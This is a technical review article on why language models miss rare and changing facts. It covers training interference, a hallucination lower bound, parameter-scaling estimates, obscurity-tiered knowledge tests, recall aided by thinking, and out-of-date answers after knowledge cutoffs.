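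push ≤ 2 √(λ δ)

λ is the utility of the strongest common feature, and δ is the part of the common tasks that the network hasn't yet learned. As δ approaches zero, so does the push, and gains from rare examples can survive until the next ones arrive.

To test this in language models, the researchers trained OLMo models with four million to four billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. Both tasks used 100 random words, to which the researchers had secretly assigned the numbers 0 to 99. In the comparison task, "address analyze pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". In the addition task, the third word stands for the last two digits of the sum of the first two words' numbers. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the rest.

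The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch (the text the model processes before each update) to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at frequencies where smaller ones failed. Only the larger models learned to add pairs they hadn't seen, and only when the examples were frequent enough.

The researchers then varied the gap between comparison examples while keeping the total number the same. A model saw one example in every batch, or ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer. So spacing matters as well as frequency, which agrees with the fading that Chang and colleagues measured.

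Huang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary text disturbed the weights most involved in the comparison task when training included 100 task examples every 100 batches. They compared the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would best improve the task, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was practically 0 in the one-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text therefore kept moving these weights by chance in the smaller model.

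These experiments tested tasks rather than facts. The comparison task requires the model to learn an arbitrary number for each word, much like a phone number for each pharmacy. But each word appears in about a hundred training pairs, and each pair gives another clue about its number, whereas the last digits of a pharmacy's phone number can be learned only from text that states them. The experiments are good evidence that interference harms learning from rare examples and that increasing model size reduces the harm, but they don't show how many exposures a fact needs.

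Interference probably also explains the strange pattern in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiments. The model soon learns 1,000 biographies that repeat constantly, so they stop changing its weights. Biographies that hardly ever repeat always contain something the model can't predict, so they keep changing the weights. On the web, millions of other rare facts may therefore interfere with learning a rare fact more than the many pages about Paris do.

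### Facts that never appear in the training text

Even a model with perfect memory would make mistakes about facts missing from its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple count in the training text can estimate how often this happens.

Suppose a small collection of text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three are about other people, each mentioned once. The *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, which here is 3/10. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, uses this rate as the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. Many singletons suggest that the collection leaves out many of the people whom such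 texts mention.

If users ask about people in the same proportions, roughly 30% of the questions concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model can only guess, and a guess is right once in 365 times, so its error rate is close to 30% even if it remembers every statement in the collection.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which:

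error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the singleton rate. It counts only questions that the training text answers exactly once, and leaves out replies such as "I don't know".
- m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. This term matters when there are few possible answers, because guesses then often succeed.
- N is the number of training examples. This term allows for chance in which examples the collection happens to contain.
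- δ measures poor calibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and their actual share of the answers in the source of the training text.

With 100 million training examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the model must get at least 18% − δ of the questions wrong (0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18). With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly exact for large collections. With 100 million examples, a method that memorises every answer it sees and guesses the rest would almost certainly get no more than 20.1% wrong.

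The proof concerns an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training text. The trained model would be the same whatever the right answer was, so we can imagine that the right answer is picked at random after training. No training method can make the model favour an answer picked that way.

The errors that the theorem guarantees concern facts that never appeared in the training data. Singletons, the facts that appeared exactly once, serve only to estimate how common questions about those unseen facts are. In theory, a model could remember every singleton. In practice it forgets many of them, for the reasons shown in the experiments on exposure and interference, so its actual error rate is probably higher than the theorem's minimum.

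The theorem's most important assumption is that the facts have no pattern. This is nearly true of birthdays and the last digits of phone numbers, but not of nationalities, which can often be guessed from names. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written only one way, and that each question comes up as often in use as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text is wrong or facts can be worded in several ways. A different mix of questions could raise or lower the error rate, since users who ask mainly about celebrities will see fewer mistakes than users who ask about village shops.

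The bound also depends on the model giving answers about as often as its training text does. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model differs so much from the training text that δ is large. Basic training on text keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by raising or lowering the probabilities of its more confident answers. Later training can teach a model to abstain more, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of grading models discourage this.

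### What more parameters change

Larger models help with rare facts mainly because the gains from each exposure last longer. More parameters also add storage roughly in proportion, but a shortage of space for digits was not the main problem. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter model. Its estimated learnability threshold, the longest gap between exposures at which gains still accumulate, was also about four times as long for paraphrased facts, at 87 billion tokens instead of 22 billion. In a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, the smaller model would need about 69 evenly spaced exposures for gains to accumulate, and the larger one about 17. Size may not account for all of this difference, because OLMo's developers trained the smaller model with larger weight changes per step, which can speed up forgetting.

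Longer training can't fully make up for a small network. Huang and colleagues start from a standard formula for a model's average prediction error (its loss):

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. L₀ is the error that no model can avoid. Unlimited text removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, so a small model always predicts some text worse than a large one. Huang and colleagues argue that this text is largely rare and complex material. With their value of α = 0.46, ten times as many parameters shrink A/N^α by about two thirds. The formula describes an average over all text, so it doesn't give the accuracy for any particular kind of fact.

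Making a model larger doesn't help it learn a fact that is missing from the training text. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues holds for every training method and contains no term for the number of parameters. If the pharmacy's phone number was never in the text, a model with a trillion parameters has the same chance of producing it as a small one. For a ten-digit number, that chance is one in ten billion, or one in a million if both models have learned the first four digits.

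## How far does making models larger help with rare facts?

Larger models store more rare facts, but researchers have disagreed widely about how large a model would need to be to answer questions about them well. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to answer such questions as well as people do, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. Later tests are more encouraging for facts on Wikipedia, most of which the largest models have stored, but these models still mostly fail on much more obscure facts.

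### The estimate of a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues got the figure of 10¹⁸, or one quintillion, by extrapolation. They tested BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters on the questions in Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). They extended this line to the accuracy of people, and of a strong system trained specifically to answer such questions.

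The same paper's introduction gives a much smaller number, 10¹⁵ parameters, as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy on long-tail questions, but doesn't name the models or questions behind it. An appendix repeats the calculation for BLOOM on TriviaQA and for the GPT-Neo model family on both question sets. The required size varies between these cases, so the smaller number may come from one of them.

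A thousandfold difference is unsurprising for such a long extrapolation. Going from 176 billion parameters to 10¹⁸ takes almost seven tenfold increases, while the BLOOM models span only two and a half. A line 1.8 times as steep, starting from the largest BLOOM model, would reach the same target at 10¹⁵ parameters. The target was also demanding, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and the models did not.

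A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Li describes accuracy on facts of similar rarity with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ N − m)))

N is the number of parameters, L is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, k sets its steepness, and m sets the size at which accuracy is half of L. If L = 1, k = 2 and m = 12, accuracy is 0.25% at one billion parameters, 12% at 100 billion, 50% at one trillion and 88% at ten trillion. Someone who tested only the one-billion and 100-billion models would see accuracy rise by about six points per tenfold increase in size. A straight line through those two points reaches 88% only at about 10²⁴ parameters. BLOOM's results did not show this steepening, but they covered a narrow range of sizes.

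### Sorting facts by obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* grew out of an informal test that Li and a few colleagues had run for three years, asking each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly reported that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from 2023. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from multiple consecutive years.

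The formal test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones, but about 82% of its questions fell in the first two tiers whatever difficulty Li asked for, so most of the harder questions come from outside records. Some are based on Wikidata and ask when a university, museum or bridge opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author.

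Li sorted the questions with six "landmark" models, ordered from weakest to strongest. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six got wrong. Li then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line for each tier:

| Tier | Landmark model that answered | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in parameters |
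|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size not published | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

The average gain is 15.9 points, but it varies widely by tier. Small models already answer most tier 1 questions correctly, so there is little left to gain. A tenfold increase in size improves accuracy greatly in tiers 3 to 5 but almost not at all in tier 7, at least among open models. The median model answers about 8% of tier 7 questions correctly, and the best models 22–28%.

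Li also looked at mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Total size explained 67% of the variation in these models' accuracy, while the number of parameters used per token explained 41%. A model's store of facts therefore seems to depend on all its parameters, including those that most tokens don't use.

The power law of mentions helps explain why accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size. In the earlier example of 10,000 facts whose mentions follow Zipf's law, the 100 most-mentioned facts account for 53% of mentions, the top 1,000 for 76%, and all 10,000 for 100%. If models store the most-mentioned facts first, a model ten times as large stores ten times as many, and people ask about facts in proportion to their mentions, then each tenfold increase in size adds about 23 percentage points of accuracy. But the model that scores 76% stores only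 a tenth of the facts, and the 9,000 it lacks are the rarest.

### What the tier system builds into the results

Much of the 16-point average follows from the way Li sorted the questions. If each landmark model answered every question in its own tier and below, and none above, the smallest would score one seventh and Kimi K2.5 five sevenths. That is a gain of 57 points for a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, before any other model is tested. The average would be lower with more tier 7 questions, so it is specific to this set of questions and not a general rate at which models acquire facts.

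Li also dropped the questions that a smaller landmark model answered and a larger one missed, about 15% of the total. Such questions are often ambiguous, but removing them makes scores seem to rise more consistently with size than they do. Still, the design did not guarantee that models from 19 developers would fall near one line relating score to size. When Li left out each model in turn and used the others to estimate its size from its score, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size.

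Refusals cause a different problem because they score zero, just like wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. In tier 5, the newer model declined 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Most of the drop probably reflects caution, which may serve users better than guessing, but the scores can't show whether the newer model's weights still contained the facts.

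Lucky guesses, however, raise the scores, particularly in tier 7. Half of that tier's questions are about researchers, and naming the correct subfield without any supporting detail earns half a point. Of the 345 researchers in the test, 62 work in computer security. If the mix is similar in every tier, a model could earn about 9% on these questions by always answering "computer security". Li also found nine tier 7 questions that were clearly too easy, including one that 64% of models answered correctly. The best models' scores of 22–28% therefore overstate how many tier 7 facts they know.

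Errors in the answer key can make questions look harder than they are. Li corrected the answers to five hard questions and ran the landmarks again. All five moved from tier 7 to tier 5 because models had already been giving the right answers.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), two members of the forum LessWrong, found more errors in the first version of the test. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, they flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. The answer to a question about the highest peak in Bangladesh was out of date, because newer surveys point to a different mountain. Sturb and LawrenceC also found that Li's code set negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the description in the paper. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more and so lost more points to the first version's penalty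 for wrong answers.

Li replied that the paper had been premature, and that an AI agent had produced its text, code and data in about four days. The figures here come from the revised version, which has no penalty and leaves out 89 faulty questions. Removing those questions slightly improved the fit between model size and accuracy.

### Newer models of the same size

On many tests, a small new model can match a much larger old one. Under the "Densing Law", the size needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. Each halving improves models of a fixed size as much as doubling their size would. In Li's data for this analysis, doubling a model's size adds 14.9 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 4.5 points. If the law applied to rare facts, models of a fixed size would therefore gain about 1.3 points a month.

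Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was only 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). The upper end would be about four points a year, so slow progress is possible. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that reward reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about two points a month.

The flat trend is the most robust result in the study. Sturb and LawrenceC re-analysed the first version's data while allowing for differences between developers and model families. They also left out the thinking versions of models, and then the open landmark models. The trend stayed close to zero in every analysis.

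Li's explanation is that developers can find more efficient ways to teach reasoning, but a model still has to store a museum's founding year. Storage is probably not the only limit, since experiments with invented facts suggest that how often a fact appears in training usually matters more. Newer models generally train on more text, but if the extra text is mostly code, exercises and more pages on common subjects, it adds few mentions of an obscure founding year. More frequent refusals in newer models could also hide some progress.

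### Facts that models have stored but fail to recall

WikiProfile, the test that Calderon and colleagues used to separate encoding from recall, also shows how the two vary with popularity and model size. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two tasks that supplied the Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words long. It counted as known only if the model passed all four questions without the passage.

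GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, a page's popularity mattered much more for recall than for encoding:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | about 83% | about 96% | 12.5 points |

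Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both encoded and recalled immediately, which is 60% for the least-viewed pages and 84% for the most-viewed. Encoding the rare facts as reliably as the popular ones would raise the 60% to only 63%, whereas recalling them as reliably would raise it to 80%. Rare facts are therefore at a disadvantage in this model mostly because it recalls them less reliably.

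Size has a clearer effect on encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share they had encoded but could not recall grew, peaking at 40% when the models answered without thinking first. Some of that growth occurred because larger models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall. The smallest model had encoded only 15% of the facts, so its share of recall failures could not exceed 15%. These figures therefore don't show that recall gets worse with size.

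### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers, helps with recalling facts as well as with arithmetic, even on questions that need no chain of reasoning, such as where Oasis played their first gig. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall immediately, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that they had not encoded.

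Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking could make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight tries is more likely to be right. But the answers to a given question became more consistently correct, which counts against this. A model could also work out the answer from other facts it knows. This is hard to rule out, but for most of the facts there is little to work out. The best explanation is that thinking produces cues. If a model first writes about Manchester's music clubs in the early 1990s, that text supplies some of the context that the original Wikipedia passage would have provided.

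Results for reversed questions fit this explanation. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. Thinking reduced the gap from nine points to two. When models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the weights did contain the link between the two names.

Thinking helped much less on Li's test. Accuracy rose in 18 of 30 comparisons between a model's thinking and non-thinking versions, with an average gain of 2.3 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, and some of the losses probably occurred because models refused more often when thinking. The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, as one would expect if thinking can help a model find a stored fact but can't supply a missing one.

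### How far the encoding result can be trusted

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if a model passes at least one of two encoding tasks, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. This difference alone can create a gap between the two rates. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six questions, it would count as encoding 96% of facts but knowing only 41%, even though no question is harder than any other.

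A model that answers one question about a fact is more likely to answer the next, so real results are not independent and the true effect of the unequal standards is smaller. Unequal standards also can't account for the whole gap, because even on questions in the original order, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded.

The passage matters more because it gives the model the subject, the period and often several related names, so the model may produce the answer even if it learned the fact only weakly. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, but relied mainly on a language model to identify them. Developers also often include Wikipedia several times in training text, so a model may have memorised the passage itself. In the earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models could recite a biography they had seen in a single wording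 and still fail almost every question about it.

The encoding test is therefore good evidence that the weights contain some information about a fact, but weaker evidence that an ordinary question could ever get the model to recall it. When models think before answering, though, ordinary questions often do lead them to recall encoded facts.

The 95–98% figure also applies to a favourable part of the long tail. Every fact in WikiProfile has a single clear answer, does not change over time and comes from Wikipedia, one of the most heavily used sources of training text. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions proved ambiguous, and fewer than half of the 5,000 candidates remained.

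### Facts rarer than those on Wikipedia

Li's questions about researchers cover rarer facts, because many of the answers appear mainly in papers and on university pages. Averaged over 140 models, the recognition rate was 59% for researchers with at least 10,000 citations and 7% for those with fewer than 100. Being associated with widely used software could make up for having few citations. Recognition rates were at least 86% for researchers associated with a very popular tool and for those with a Wikipedia page. Tutorials, course notes and manuals mention such researchers far more often than the academic literature does.

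Li's Wikidata questions show the same pattern. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding or opening year only 47%. A famous bridge's name appears in thousands of documents, few of which include its opening year. Founding years of towns were especially hard, probably because the date often appears only in the history section of the town's Wikipedia page. Founding years of journals were easier than the journals' prominence would suggest.

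These results are compatible with WikiProfile, although the two studies overlap. Half of Li's tier 7 comes from Wikidata, and many of those institutions and places have Wikipedia pages. Nobody has given models the relevant passages for these questions, so some of the facts may also be in the models' weights. Thinking raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in Li's test, from 16.5% to 46.4% in tier 6, which suggests that the model had stored many of those facts. Thinking brought no such benefit in tier 7.

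The largest models probably store most of what Wikipedia states, even on little-read pages, but sometimes need help to recall it. They often lack facts that appear on only a few obscure pages. Smaller models also lack facts that are much less rare, as the Gemma results show.

An experiment on the internals of smaller models supports this. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from five families. They took answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95% and measured how highly the model ranked the first token of the correct answer among all tokens in its vocabulary.

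In Mistral 7B, the correct token ranked first for 94% of the confident correct answers, but for only about 4% of the confident errors. The 4% figure is low almost by definition, because an answer that begins with the right token is usually right. More informatively, the correct token ranked below 50th in over 35% of the confident errors, so in those cases the model had not narrowly missed the right answer. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to look for a hidden correct answer, and found none.

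Confident errors were most common for subjects with roughly 10 to 10,000 monthly Wikipedia page views, which are in the middle and lower parts of the popularity range. The experiment suggests that when a small model is confidently wrong about such a subject, it has often not stored the fact in a usable form. The models received no passage that might have raised the rank of the correct token, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they stored the fact in WikiProfile's sense. It also leaves out hesitant errors, where near misses are probably more common.

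### Size and facts with two versions

ElephantBench, the test by Pan and colleagues in which sources disagree about a fact, offers a check on the effect of size that doesn't depend on landmark models. Its questions come from web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from training text, although each answer also needed support from an authoritative source. The Qwen3.5 family shows what happens as a model grows:

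| Qwen3.5 model | Gave both versions | Gave one version | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 9 billion | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| 27 billion | 19% | 55% | 25% |
| 122 billion | 28% | 57% | 15% |
| 397 billion | 32% | 59% | 9% |

Failures became rare as models grew, and the share of answers with both versions rose by about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. Larger models can therefore give one of Mother Teresa's reported birth dates well before they reliably give both. The less common version is itself a rare fact, even when the subject is famous.

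The results depended on much more than size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, gave both versions 32% of the time, no more often than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. But it failed less often, so it may know more while listing fewer alternatives. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model gave both versions 10% of the time, compared with 19% for its Qwen3.5 predecessor of the same size. As in Li's results, a later release date did not mean better recall.

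Thinking had mixed effects here. It raised the share of answers that gave both versions by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 points for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters gained only one to four points, and the two smallest models did slightly worse. In some cases where thinking made the answer worse, the model had concluded in its reasoning that one version was the consensus and left out the other.

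Different models also remember different facts. When Pan and colleagues took the best answer to each question from all 32 models, the share of questions answered with both versions rose from 52% for the best single model to 81%. No model gave both versions for the remaining 206 questions, though at least one model gave a correct version for every question. The pooled score overstates how well the models perform, because picking the best answer requires already knowing the correct ones. But it shows that some models learned much of what others missed, so training text and methods matter as well as size.

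### Closed-book scores in late 2026

Leading models have continued to improve at answering from memory. One common measure is SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. GPT-4 originally found these questions difficult. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

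Comparisons between developers were less reliable until recently because some models declined far more questions than others. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of the test. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess because wrong answers carry no penalty. The average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%, and the group retired its older scores. The new scores measure stored knowledge better, but they also include more lucky guesses.

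A second test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, covers specialist knowledge in economically important fields. In late 2026, the best accuracy was 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66%. Around April, the best result Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, by GPT-5.5. An 11-point increase within a year is large for a test of recall and shows that leading models have not reached a ceiling.

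It is unclear how much of the increase comes from size, because the developers of these models don't publish parameter counts. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that a large number of parameters and extensive training computation might be the reason. Better recall through thinking, newer training text and fewer refusals could all have contributed to the gains since then. Training on the test questions could also have contributed, and Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

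## Why do models repeat facts that have since changed?

Larger models store more facts and recall them more reliably, but they can still give last year's prime minister as the current one. Such errors have two main causes. Sometimes the fact changed after the training cutoff, so the training text never contained the new value and only newer information can correct the answer. In other cases the text contained both values, and the model tends to give the older one. If the model has learned the newer value, rewording the question can sometimes bring it out.

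### Changes after the cutoff

Suppose that half of all facts of a certain kind change every h months, and that a model has every value right at its cutoff. The share that still holds t months later is:

share still correct = 2^(−t/h)

Half the values still hold after h months, a quarter after 2h months, and an eighth after 3h months. These fractions set an upper limit on the model's accuracy that doesn't depend on its number of parameters. A larger model may come closer to the limit because it knows more of the values at the cutoff, but it can't exceed it.

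The table below uses illustrative rates of change: half of a group of offices change hands every four years, and half of a shop's prices change every three months. The first two rows roughly match the age of Claude Fable 5's knowledge at the model's release and at its earliest possible retirement.

| Months since the cutoff | Office-holders still correct (h = 48) | Prices still correct (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|
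| 4 | 94% | 40% |
| 16 | 79% | 2% |
| 24 | 71% | 0.4% |

A model that knew only 90% of the office-holders at its cutoff would get about 71% right after 16 months (0.90 × 0.79).

The formula assumes that a value is equally likely to change in any month, however long it has stood, but many offices change hands at elections, so many answers become wrong at once. It also needs a separate h for each kind of fact. If half of all questions concern these offices and half these prices, 67% of the answers hold after four months and 41% after sixteen, because most answers about prices become wrong early and most answers about offices much later. The formula also treats every change as permanent and unpredictable. A price can return to its old level, and a model may know of a handover that was scheduled before its cutoff, so the true share can be slightly above the limit.

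### Test sets go out of date too

The answer keys for testing models also go out of date. SelfAware, a test set released in 2023, lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified the time-sensitive questions in five popular test sets and used an automated web search to find the answers that were correct in July 2025. The last column below is calculated by applying the decay formula to their results, counting from each set's release date.

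| Test set | Released | Time-sensitive answers out of date | Implied h |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 12 years |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 4 years |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 15 years |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 5 years |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 4 years |

The implied values of h differ by a factor of more than three, so no single rate fits all changeable facts. The values are also rough, because some of the apparent changes are search errors. When people checked a sample, the search system's answer matched the evidence it had found about 90% of the time. Many of SelfAware's questions also came from older test sets, so their answers had more than two years to go out of date.

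Models lose points under these outdated answer keys when they know newer facts, so a low score can mean that a model is more up to date than the test. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test set.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

A stated cutoff gives only an approximate age, t, for a model's knowledge, though it is usually close for recent events. *FinCutBench* (2026) measures where a model's financial knowledge ends, and its results for a Gemini model (March 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026) matched the developers' dates. Two OpenAI models had knowledge from two and four months after their stated cutoffs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data, and the measured date was February. The last few months of training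 data may therefore add little that the model can use.

Some discrepancies are larger. Pęzik and colleagues found that the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got much worse for events after September 2023, although they list its declared cutoff as July 2024. The model still declined only 32% of questions about later events.

Frequently revised pages cause a different problem, because the training text can contain many versions of the same page. *Dated Data* collected a version of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for each month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured how well models predicted each version. A model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best.

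The training text of the RedPajama models included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet these models best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in their training text were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. Deduplication programs, which remove repeated pages, missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters all had the same effective cutoff (the date of the versions they predicted best), as expected for models trained on the same text.

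Developers can shift the effective cutoff by repeating the version they want. The Pile, a collection of training text, deliberately includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020 three times, and models trained on it best predicted Wikipedia versions from that month. Deduplicating the Pile removed the extra copies, and Pythia models trained on the deduplicated text had an earlier effective cutoff.

The age of a model's knowledge can also vary from fact to fact. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts in three wordings each. Some answers were correct for about 2023, when the models' training text ends, while others had been correct only in earlier years.

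### When the older value wins

If the training text contains both an old value and its replacement, a model may learn both and still answer with the old one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this *parametric temporal conflict*. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They then tested four small open models without chat training, comparing the probabilities each model gave to the old and new holders' names.

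To separate conflict from missing knowledge, they first asked a dated question, such as "As of 2023, who was the head coach of this team?" They kept a case only if the model then gave the new holder's name an average probability of at least about 5% per token. A kept case counted as a conflict if the plain question ("Who is the head coach of this team?") favoured the old holder and the dated question favoured the new one. They then tried several ways of restoring the newer answer to the plain question:

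| Model | Kept cases in conflict | Restored by a date | Restored by asking for the most up-to-date fact | Restored by activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.1% | 61% | 42% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 7.1% | 78% | 28% | 85% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 8.5% | 79% | 15% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.3% | 81% | 19% | 82% |

Adding a date works so often partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They counted a case as a conflict only if the model had already favoured the newer holder when asked one dated question. The table shows that a second wording, putting the date before the plain question, usually works too. It doesn't show that a date would correct 61–81% of all stale answers.

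Most of the stale preferences in this experiment did not meet the definition of a conflict. When asked the plain question, the models favoured the old holder in 53–54% of the 8,746 cases. For Llama, that is roughly 4,700 cases, of which only 596 were conflicts. In the rest, the model either had too weak a memory of the new holder or favoured the old one even when the question included a date.

*Activation patching* tests where in the network the preference for the older value can be reversed. The researchers ran a model on the dated question and saved the numbers that represented the last token at one layer. They then ran the plain question and swapped in the saved numbers at the same layer. Each model's most effective layer was in the last quarter of the network, and the swap there changed the answer in 72–85% of the conflicts. In Llama it was the last layer, where the numbers already largely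 determine the next word, so a changed answer there is weak evidence about where the preference arises.

In a second experiment with a better control, Hossain and colleagues averaged the change that adding a date to a question makes to the model's internal numbers, then added that average to the numbers for the undated question. This restored the newer answer in 29–62% of conflicts, compared with 18–31% when they added a random change of the same size. The gap was large for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (62% against 18%) but small for Mistral (29% against 24%).

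These methods are hard to use in practice because an operator doesn't know which questions involve a conflict. The researchers trained a classifier to detect conflicts from a model's internal activity, but it scored only 0.47–0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for these methods also come from comparing two given names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text without a name, and none of the methods consistently got them to name the newer holder.

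### Does the conflict get worse in larger models?

The conflict rate rises from the smallest model to the largest in the table, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the models come from three families with different training text, tokenizers and cutoffs. Llama has a later cutoff than the others, so its training text could include more of the recent replacements, and a replacement can only cause a conflict if it appeared in the model's training text.

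The two Qwen models allow a fairer comparison because they share a design and training text. The rate rose from 4.1% in the smaller model to 7.1% in the larger one. But the larger model also recalls more of the new holders, so the two rates cover different sets of cases, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The results at least suggest that the problem is not limited to the smallest models.

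Models probably repeat the old value because it appeared in years of text, while the new one began appearing only around the time of the change. The many old page versions in web crawls fit this explanation. But Hossain and colleagues didn't count how often each name appeared in the training text, so their experiment doesn't test it directly. Their four models also seldom conflicted over the same facts. Of the 1,287 cases in conflict in at least one model, only six were in conflict in all four.

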